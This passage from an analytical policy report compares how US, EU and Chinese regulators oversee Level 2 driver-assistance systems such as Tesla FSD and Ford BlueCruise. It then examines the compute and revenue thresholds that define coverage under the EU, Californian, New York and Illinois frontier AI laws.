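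The NTSB also blamed insufficient federal oversight. All four versions of the Department of Transportation's automated-vehicle policy address only Levels 3 to 5, so they leave out Level 2, as many autonomous-vehicle statutes do. The NTSB concluded that the absence of guidance for Level 2 "has led to safety-critical design gaps", including that drivers can switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running. No federal rule requires a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on, although the NTSB had asked for such data in 2017. Police and investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on in both crashes.

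### Why the federal crash counts cannot rank makers

Since July 2021 a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. It covers crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is involved. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford had filed 35 reports, and only two manufacturers besides Tesla had filed more, with 60 and 99.

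Crash reports alone don't show that Tesla's software is far more dangerous than other makers', because a maker can report only the crashes it hears about. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company wirelessly, and 83% of its reports listed this telematic data as the source. Ford's telematic programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum that its staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators got in touch.

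About 74% of all reports came from telematics, and 95% of those were Tesla's. Without them, Tesla has roughly 420 reports and all other makers combined have 320, a ratio of about 1.3 to one instead of nearly six to one. This comparison isn't fair either, since Tesla would have heard about some of these crashes in other ways, but it suggests how much of the gap could come from differences in detection.

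The second problem is that the order collects crash counts but not the miles driven with Level 2, so it does not give crash rates. If two makers' software is equally safe but one maker's customers use it for ten times as many miles, they will have ten times as many crashes. Other makers' systems are also common. Among 2023 models from companies that account for 80% of the American fleet, not including Tesla, 54% had lane centring, which makes a Level 2 system when combined with adaptive cruise control. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

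A report that the software was engaged does not prove that it caused the crash. In July 2026, Campbell (2026) reported that NTSB investigators had confirmed that a Tesla driver overrode the Full Self-Driving system in a fatal crash. A human who takes control at the wrong moment can also cause a crash, and a 30-second window will include many such cases.

Public accounts of a crash can also miss that driver assistance was on. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and public accounts did not mention driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked the system's status as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in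 three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that journalists later identified three more fatal crashes of this kind in the same records. Because Tesla's filings are redacted, outsiders can learn that the system was on but often not what it did.

### Cars with and without Level 2

A better method is to compare similar cars with and without the feature. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did this in 2024. As the NTSB describes the study, she compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with rates for the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. After adjusting for factors such as headlight ratings and visibility, she found that Level 2 did not lower crash rates and concluded that it was mainly a convenience.

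This design counts every mile the cars travelled, so the result is not skewed if drivers switch the system on mainly on easy roads. But counting every mile can also hide a modest effect. If owners used Level 2 for a tenth of their miles and it cut crashes on those miles by 20%, their overall crash rate would fall by only 2%. A study could easily miss a change that small, whether a decrease or an increase.

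The cars were also old. The Nissans were Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and the BMWs were from 2013 to 2017, so the study provides no direct evidence about BlueCruise or Full Self-Driving. Its results are hard to extrapolate to newer systems because newer software makes fewer mistakes but may also get less supervision.

Still, the finding weakens a common argument for regulating Level 2 lightly, which is that the technology saves lives and rules would slow it down. The evidence that emergency braking and collision warnings prevent crashes is much stronger, and drivers can have both without software that steers for them.

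### NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's two investigations of Tesla's FSD software concern different ways supervision can fail. The first concerns poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla built a system to detect when their view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

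The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. The agency believed this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so even Tesla's large crash total may be incomplete.

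In March 2026 NHTSA raised the inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, according to Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. It was still open on 2 July, when the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). In that letter, NHTSA raised the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know the software had reached its limits, or did not know that they were responsible for stepping in. The second possibility would be striking because the product's legal status depends on the driver's supervision.

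The other investigation began in October 2025 and concerns cars that break traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Most of the reports involved cars driving through red lights or turning into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped properly, then set off while the light was still red.

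In the red-light cases the software did something wrong, whereas in the BlueCruise crashes it failed to act and the driver was not watching. NHTSA is asking whether a driver who was watching had time to stop the car. A person who sees the car halt at a red light has good reason to relax, and may have only a moment to react when it moves off. Better attention-tracking cameras would do little to solve this problem.

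Opening an investigation is not a finding that a defect exists, and neither document contains one.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its software makes driving safer, citing the number of miles driven per crash. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported about one crash for every 6.4 million miles with Autopilot in use and one for every million miles in Teslas without it. It put the American average at about one for every 700,000 miles. By these figures, driving with Autopilot is roughly nine times as safe as average driving.

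Tesla's comparison with the national average is the weaker of the two. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the national figure is based on crashes reported to the police, many of which are too minor to set off an airbag. The average car on American roads is also older than the average Tesla and less likely to have emergency braking.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes those differences but not the difference in roads. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Suppose motorways have one crash for every 2 million miles and city streets one for every 500,000, and the software is as safe as a human on both. If 90% of the software's miles are on motorways and 30% of the human's are, the software will average about one crash for every 1.5 million miles and the human about one for every 650,000. The software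 would seem more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

That example does not explain a sixfold gap, and some of Tesla's advantage may be real. But drivers also tend to turn the system off in bad weather or confusing traffic, so the hardest miles count as manual. When a driver takes over to prevent a crash, the safe miles before it still count toward the software's record.

The definition of a crash with the software on varies. Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's July letter uses 15 seconds and the reporting order uses 30. If a driver takes control ten seconds before impact, the crash counts as manual driving in Tesla's statistics but as a Level 2 crash under the other two definitions.

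In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, including manual driving. With the missing mileage, investigators may be able to calculate crash rates for the same model with FSD on and off. NHTSA asked for the type of road in each crash but not for mileage by type of road, so the problem in the worked example would remain.

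### More dangerous than what?

The best evidence comparing Level 2 automation with an ordinary modern car is Cicchino's, which shows no benefit but does not prove harm. The BlueCruise crashes and the FSD investigations show how Level 2 systems could cause extra crashes, but we cannot learn from crashes alone how many the software prevented.

To compare the danger of Level 2 systems with that of the Level 3 to 5 systems the special regimes cover, we would need crash rates for both on similar roads. Makers report Level 3 to 5 crashes under a separate part of the federal order, and the driving is different, since a robotaxi may spend its day on city streets while BlueCruise is on a motorway. The figures here don't include comparable rates, so they cannot support the claim that Level 2 is as dangerous, or that it is less so.

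A weaker version of the premise is better supported. Level 2 cars share important hazards with more automated ones, such as software that misses a stopped vehicle or drives through a red light. They also have a hazard of their own, because their safety depends on the driver's attention, which the product tends to erode. The driver also prevents some crashes, and whether this outweighs the risk from inattention probably varies with the software, the road and the driver.

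More than half of new cars from the largest makers can already do Level 2 driving. Across that many cars, a change in risk too small for a study like Cicchino's to detect could still cause or prevent many deaths.

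## How regulators have reached Level 2 cars

A Level 2 car that needs no autonomous-vehicle permit is still subject to ordinary vehicle law, which differs between countries. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator checks them after they go on sale. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a model before it can be sold. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, drew this contrast in 2026 when it explained its approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which it had tested for more than a year and a half. Some American owners had been using a beta version on city streets since October 2020.

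### Recalls

NHTSA has relied on its power to treat a flaw in a particular Level 2 system as a safety defect, which the maker must then fix through a recall. It could write a safety standard for Level 2 systems that every car would have to meet, but it has not done so.

The largest such case concerned Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. The company did not accept the agency's analysis, but it sent owners a software update with stronger reminders to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed.

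A recall changes the product itself, and a maker that can deliver the fix as software can reach most of its cars quickly. But the agency usually needs a pattern of crashes before it acts, and it deals with one maker at a time, so the Autopilot recall did not change Ford's driver monitoring. The inquiry into FSD in poor visibility was still open in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the fatal crash it covers. Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that federal defect enforcement was often "incredibly slow and ineffective". His group campaigns for stricter rules, but the length of the FSD inquiry supports his point about slowness.

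### Crash reports

Standing General Order 2021-01, which produced the federal crash counts, is an order to manufacturers rather than a regulation, so NHTSA can amend it easily. By mid-2026 it was on its third amended version. Brooks called the order a powerful enforcement tool but complained that frequent changes threaten the consistency of the data, that companies can redact reports without a reasonable claim of confidentiality, and that the agency could revoke it at any time. He supported the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would write the reporting duty into statute and extend it to incidents short of a crash.

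The order starts at Level 2, one level lower than most autonomous-vehicle laws, which makes sense because filing a crash report takes little effort.

### The NTSB's requests

In April 2026, after its BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB asked NHTSA for three new requirements for new cars with Level 2 capability. The cars would have to notify their makers automatically of reportable crashes. Their event data recorders would have to store whether the Level 2 system was available and engaged, and what alerts it gave. Their driver monitoring would have to add up short glances away from the road over time, and distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen. Ford's system lacked these last two abilities in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

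The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds based on what a system can handle. It asked Ford to let BlueCruise run only when emergency braking is on, and to allow less speeding.

None of the recipients has to comply. In 2017 the NTSB asked the department to define the data that investigators need from automated cars, and asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems on. Almost nine years later the NTSB marked those requests "Unacceptable Action", closed them and replaced them with the new ones.

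### Names and advertising in California

SB 1398, a 2022 California law, regulates how companies describe Level 2 features. *California Law Tries To Force Tesla To Rename ‘FSD’ Product* quotes its main provisions. Anyone who sells a new car with a Level 2 feature, or adds one through an update, must give the owner a notice that names the feature and describes its limits. Manufacturers and dealers also may not use a name or marketing language that would lead "a reasonable person to believe" that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle.

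The essay predicted that Tesla could comply and keep the name by reserving it for the driverless product it hoped to deliver later. It also argued that FSD's own users were not confused, because the software was then so poor that anyone who trusted it would crash on almost every trip.

A clear name can correct a buyer's false belief about what the car does, but it does not prevent automation complacency.

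The California DMV's advertising case against Tesla concerned statements that began in May 2021, before SB 1398 existed. The agency first filed in July 2022 and dates its accusations to November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. In December 2025 the DMV agreed that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, but it put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply.

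Tesla had by then replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which it was still using in the United States in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). More than four years after the advertisements appeared, the state had obtained a ruling on the company's wording and the addition of "(Supervised)" to a product name. The case did not address how the software drives or how closely it monitors the driver.

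### Lawsuits

A civil jury can consider the design as well as the advertising. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

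The verdict is important because Tesla usually argues that the driver is responsible at all times. The jury blamed the driver for most of the harm but still held the company liable for its share. However, the case took more than six years, and a verdict gives other manufacturers only a rough idea of what a jury will consider careless. It does not specify how many seconds of inattention a car should allow.

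### The SELF DRIVE Act

In January 2026 Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles. According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the act would apply to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5 and would adopt SAE's levels in federal law for the first time. It was the third bill of that name, after versions in 2017 and 2021.

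The manufacturer of an automated driving system would have to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The manufacturer would have to show, for example, that the car can detect and respond to the school buses and emergency vehicles it is likely to meet. It would give the safety case to the Department of Transportation on request but would not need approval before selling the car. In return, states could not ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had completed a safety case.

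Supporters of federal legislation want to replace a "patchwork" of state laws. Some states require permits, some allow only pilot projects, and others require a driver behind the wheel, so a company planning a national robotaxi service has to deal with each state's rules. Level 2 cars are already sold without these permits, which may be why the federal bill leaves them out.

Brooks objected that the definition "would federalize the Level 2 Loophole". He argued that Level 2 resembles Level 3 in the most important respect, since both depend on a human who can take over within seconds. He also pointed out that Level 2 cars had been implicated in many more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3 to 5 combined. Those figures are totals rather than rates, like the federal crash counts, but they still matter to a legislature deciding which cars deserve attention.

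The pre-emption clause Sidley describes covers only automated driving systems, so a state could apparently keep a law like SB 1398. But Brooks noted that federal law already prevents states from regulating vehicle performance. States would therefore have little authority to require better driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, and the federal bill would not require it either.

The bill might reduce the oversight that Level 2 cars get now. It would create a national database of serious crashes in which an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) was engaged. Manufacturers would also start reporting the miles driven with these systems engaged, every quarter for at least five years. According to Sidley, the database would replace Standing General Order 2021-01, which also covers Level 2. Unless NHTSA issued a new order, manufacturers could then stop reporting Level 2 crashes.

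By mid-June 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The committee's leaders hoped to include it in a large transport funding bill. Another committee had already voted 62 to 2 to approve a version of that funding bill with similar rules for automated lorries. Those rules also concern automated driving systems and use J3016's definitions.

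### Type approval in Europe

European regulators have reached Level 2 cars through vehicle approval rather than an autonomous-vehicle law. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components, and it treats a driver-assistance system as a component. UN Regulation 171 sets technical rules specifically for "driver control assistance systems", the kind of product that American autonomous-vehicle statutes exclude.

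Tesla's software did not fit those rules. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, said that similar systems already on the market can steer but require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It said hands-free systems can get approval for motorways. Tesla also wanted hands-free driving on other roads, with a speed setting that adapts to surrounding traffic.

The software's design was also a problem. *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), distinguished traditional systems, which have separate stages for sensing, planning and acting, from "end-to-end" systems, in which one large machine-learning model controls the car directly from sensor data. The officials said such a model sometimes cannot practically be held to specific limits. It is also difficult to test in the traditional way, which depends on repeating a manoeuvre and getting the same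 result.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation provides a way round this by letting a manufacturer ask for an exemption if new technology is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it cannot meet, and present test results to prove it. The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states can accept it for their own territory, and a vote of all member states can extend it to the whole Union.

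Ford had already used Article 39 to get European approval for hands-free driving with BlueCruise on motorways. Approval before sale therefore does not guarantee that a system will avoid failures like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, although its American and European versions may differ.

### The Dutch review of Tesla's system

RDW approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026. The cars check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, and they temporarily lock the system if a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention. RDW said it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, and had used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. After approval, it required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

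RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, reported that almost 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent, obvious faults but not about deaths. Ordinary driving in western Europe kills roughly five people per billion kilometres, which works out to about 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres. Even a system several times more dangerous than a human driver would probably have caused no deaths over that distance.

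RDW became more cautious in describing FSD. It first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", then in June called it "at least as safe", which is closer to the test in Article 39. Both statements compare FSD with other assistance systems or with existing technical requirements. They do not establish that a driver is safer with Level 2 software than without it, a benefit that the best American study failed to find.

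Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, described research that Tesla sent to regulators in other member states. Tesla compared cars its professional drivers operated with FSD to cars driven by ordinary owners. It had too few FSD miles to compare crash rates, so it used substitutes such as hard braking, horn use and indicator use. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the work for Reuters said it provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Professional drivers are also the least likely to become complacent, so the comparison can miss the main hazard of Level 2.

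RDW replied that it had not relied only on the manufacturer's information and that its own experts had checked Tesla's statistics. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

### From one country to the whole Union

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by 12 June, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. Latvia became the tenth country in October. Vimal (2026), in *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*, reported Finland's decision in November. These countries did not repeat RDW's tests.

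Other governments objected, especially to a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In June the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In September the ETSC argued that the setting breached UN and EU rules (ETSC, 2026, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*). Germany offered to vote yes if Tesla changed the system's name and limited the speed margin to 10%, a Chinese news site reported (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*).

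Tesla did both. In October it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and on 3 November RDW approved a maximum margin of 10%, or 55 km/h on the same road. The margin resets to zero every time the car starts. France had also complained about driver monitoring, which Tesla then tightened. On 4 December France announced that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

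After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB could only ask Ford to reduce how much speeding the system allows. European governments got a similar change from Tesla in about five months, because Tesla needed their votes. Germany's demand about the name of Tesla's system also succeeded within months, after California had spent years on a similar complaint. The Dutch authority had originally approved the 50% speeding setting in its technical review, so the improvement came from the wider European vote.

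The committee of member states is due to discuss the approval on 15 December 2026, though the draft agenda lists only a "possible vote". Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, counted twelve approving countries, with about 28.7% of the population. Germany, France and Italy have all signalled support and together have nearly half the population. If all fifteen vote yes, the proposal would comfortably exceed the population requirement but only just meet the country requirement.

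Accounts differ on what happens if the vote fails. Reuters reported that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. In an earlier statement, RDW said that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other states could decide for themselves. Reuters may be describing a formal refusal, and RDW a vote that falls short of the required majority.

### China's Level 2 standard

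China has issued a mandatory product standard, GB 47955-2026, for what it calls combined driver assistance. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it covers three types of system: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a route. The standard sets minimum requirements for what the systems do, what data they record and how they interact with the driver. It also covers manufacturers' safety processes and the instructions and training they give users.

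The industry ministry said that 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 had combined driver assistance, and that the Level 2 standard filled a gap in basic safety rules. A separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 will follow on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode. China will still distinguish Level 2 from Level 3, but manufacturers on both sides of the line will have to meet a binding technical standard, so the boundary will affect their obligations much less than it does in American law. How strict the Level 2 standard is will depend on its detailed tests and on how the ministry enforces them.

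### The same car in three places

| | United States | European Union | China from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Maker certifies its own car; no federal standard for Level 2 | Authority tests and approves the system | System must meet a mandatory standard |
| Driver monitoring | No federal requirement; weak monitoring may lead to a recall | Part of the approval; Tesla tightened it after objections | Standard covers interaction with the driver |
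| Data | Makers report certain crashes, without mileage | Tesla reports to RDW monthly | Standard covers data recording |
| Name and instructions | California restricts names and requires a notice | Germany made a new name a condition of its vote | Standard covers user instructions and training |
| If the system proves dangerous | Investigation, recall, lawsuits | Authority can investigate and impose measures | Standard supports quality supervision and tracing of causes |

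American regulators have reached Level 2 cars in several ways, even though these cars fall outside autonomous-vehicle law. But a federal agency has changed the design of a Level 2 system mainly after crashes, and manufacturers do not have to show before sale that drivers will supervise the system. European regulation also has a weakness after cars are sold. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants independent investigators to treat crashes involving these systems more like aviation accidents, because a software fault affects every car running the same version.

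### What approval costs

Requiring approval delays a product, and the delay is harmful if the product would have saved lives. Nobody has shown that Level 2 systems save lives, so it is hard to count the eighteen months of Dutch testing as a large loss to safety, though the wait inconvenienced drivers who wanted the feature. If a later system did prevent many crashes, the same delay would be a much more serious objection to requiring approval.

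The manufacturer also pays for the review. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, drawing on the Reuters documents, that RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work. At that rate, eighteen months would cost about €1.3 million, or around €33 for each of the 40,000 Dutch cars using the system by June. That is little for Tesla but could matter to a small company with few cars to spread the cost over.

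Tesla's payments to RDW, and their long and close work together, may have weakened the Dutch regulator's independence. Tesla called the bill "extremely high" and withheld payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely instead of sending an inspector. Five experts who read the correspondence for Reuters had concerns about RDW's impartiality. The authority said that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise it. The emails show that Tesla pressed RDW and that RDW made some accommodations, but not that RDW approved a system it believed unsafe. Any mistake RDW made would also affect other countries, because their regulators relied heavily on its work.

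Detailed rules can also hold back new designs. Regulation 171 is written for systems whose limits engineers can specify one by one, and Tesla's does not work that way. Without the Article 39 exemption, Tesla would have had to change the software or wait for new rules. The exemption reduces this problem, but the maker and the authority still have to assess how each software update affects the exemption. For the November changes, this took little work because RDW decided that the original approval still applied as written.

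Exemptions can also change the rules for everyone else. According to the ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, if the member states authorise Tesla's system, Article 40 requires the European Commission to start adapting the rules that the system could not meet. In practice, the Commission would have to propose amendments to Regulation 171. The ETSC objected that a committee would then decide whether to allow hands-free driving beyond motorways, a major policy question, in closed meetings and on the basis of one company's application.

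## Which models and developers frontier AI laws cover

American regulators have overseen Level 2 cars mostly through ordinary vehicle law and a national safety agency. No American agency does this for AI models, so more depends on the scope definitions in the few laws written for frontier models, a legal category for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws. All four start with a training compute threshold, but only the EU's law lets officials cover a dangerous model that falls below it.

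### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU AI Act, training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". The Act's current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has those capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An explanatory passage in the Act, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

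Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

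The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and compute. Under preliminary European Commission guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can also be decisive. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

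The two companies that used 1.01 × 10^25 and 0.99 × 10^25 operations therefore differ mainly in who has to make the case. The company above the line must persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. If the model is below the line, the Commission must find out that it is unusually capable and then justify designating it. In principle, the company below the line must also notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities, because that duty applies whatever the model's compute. But the company judges those capabilities itself, much as a carmaker assigns the SAE level of its own software.

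Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. So a company can't avoid the ordinary duties by releasing only the compact version.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model, require changes, or ask a company to withdraw it. It intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if those are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

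### The American line at 10^26

The American threshold is ten times higher. It goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the order imposed reporting requirements at 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

Lawmakers tried several ways of narrowing coverage to big companies. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the compute test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. It would also have required a state agency to update the definition by regulation every year from 2027. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but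 necessary tools" and recommended that policymakers be ready to replace the metric as well as change the number.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reported. It replaces the cost test with a revenue test. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

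New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That first version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), used SB 1047's paired thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Negotiators then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The changes removed the ban and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

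Duties this light would have justified a lower threshold. New York's negotiators widened the definition slightly by dropping the cost test, but they did not change the compute threshold.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws.

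| Law | Trigger | Duties above the line | Duties below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, other evidence of high-impact capabilities, or designation | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; summarise the training data |
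| California, New York and Illinois: compute line | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Publish basic facts about each released model; report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others); make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None under these laws |
| The same three states: revenue line | Compute line, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; report on risks from internal use. New York and Illinois add registration, and Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028 | Compute-line duties only |

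The "basic facts" a developer must publish are its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. They include nothing about how dangerous the model might be. In California and New York, the fines for breaking these laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot fine a smaller company that does not publish this report.

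### Three test developers

A firm with $3 billion in revenue could train its most compute-intensive model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. It would not be a frontier developer, and none of the three state laws would apply to it. If the model contributed to a disaster, those laws would not require the firm to report it, although California and Illinois "encourage" such reports. If the firm updated the model with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the firm would have every duty in the table.

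The same model uses nine times the EU's compute threshold, so the firm would have to cut its planned compute to a ninth to avoid the presumption there as well.

Even if the rich firm also has a larger model trained with more than 10^26 operations, its safety framework must cover only its frontier models, so the smaller model remains outside it. California's whistleblower rules are broader. They define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so they could protect an employee responsible for safety from retaliation for reporting a danger from the smaller model.

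A start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On the A100 processors described earlier, that would take about 106 million processor-hours. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour, the run would cost $106 million, so the company is small only in revenue. The American states would require it to publish the basic facts, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but not to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. If its revenue grew from $400 million one year to $5 billion the next, it would not become a large frontier developer until the year after that. The EU would apply all its systemic-risk duties to the start-up from the start, because its test ignores revenue.

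Under New York's original cost test, whether this company was covered would have depended on the price of compute. Its training run would have cost over $100 million and been covered at $1 an hour, but the same run would have cost $95 million and been exempt at 90 cents an hour.

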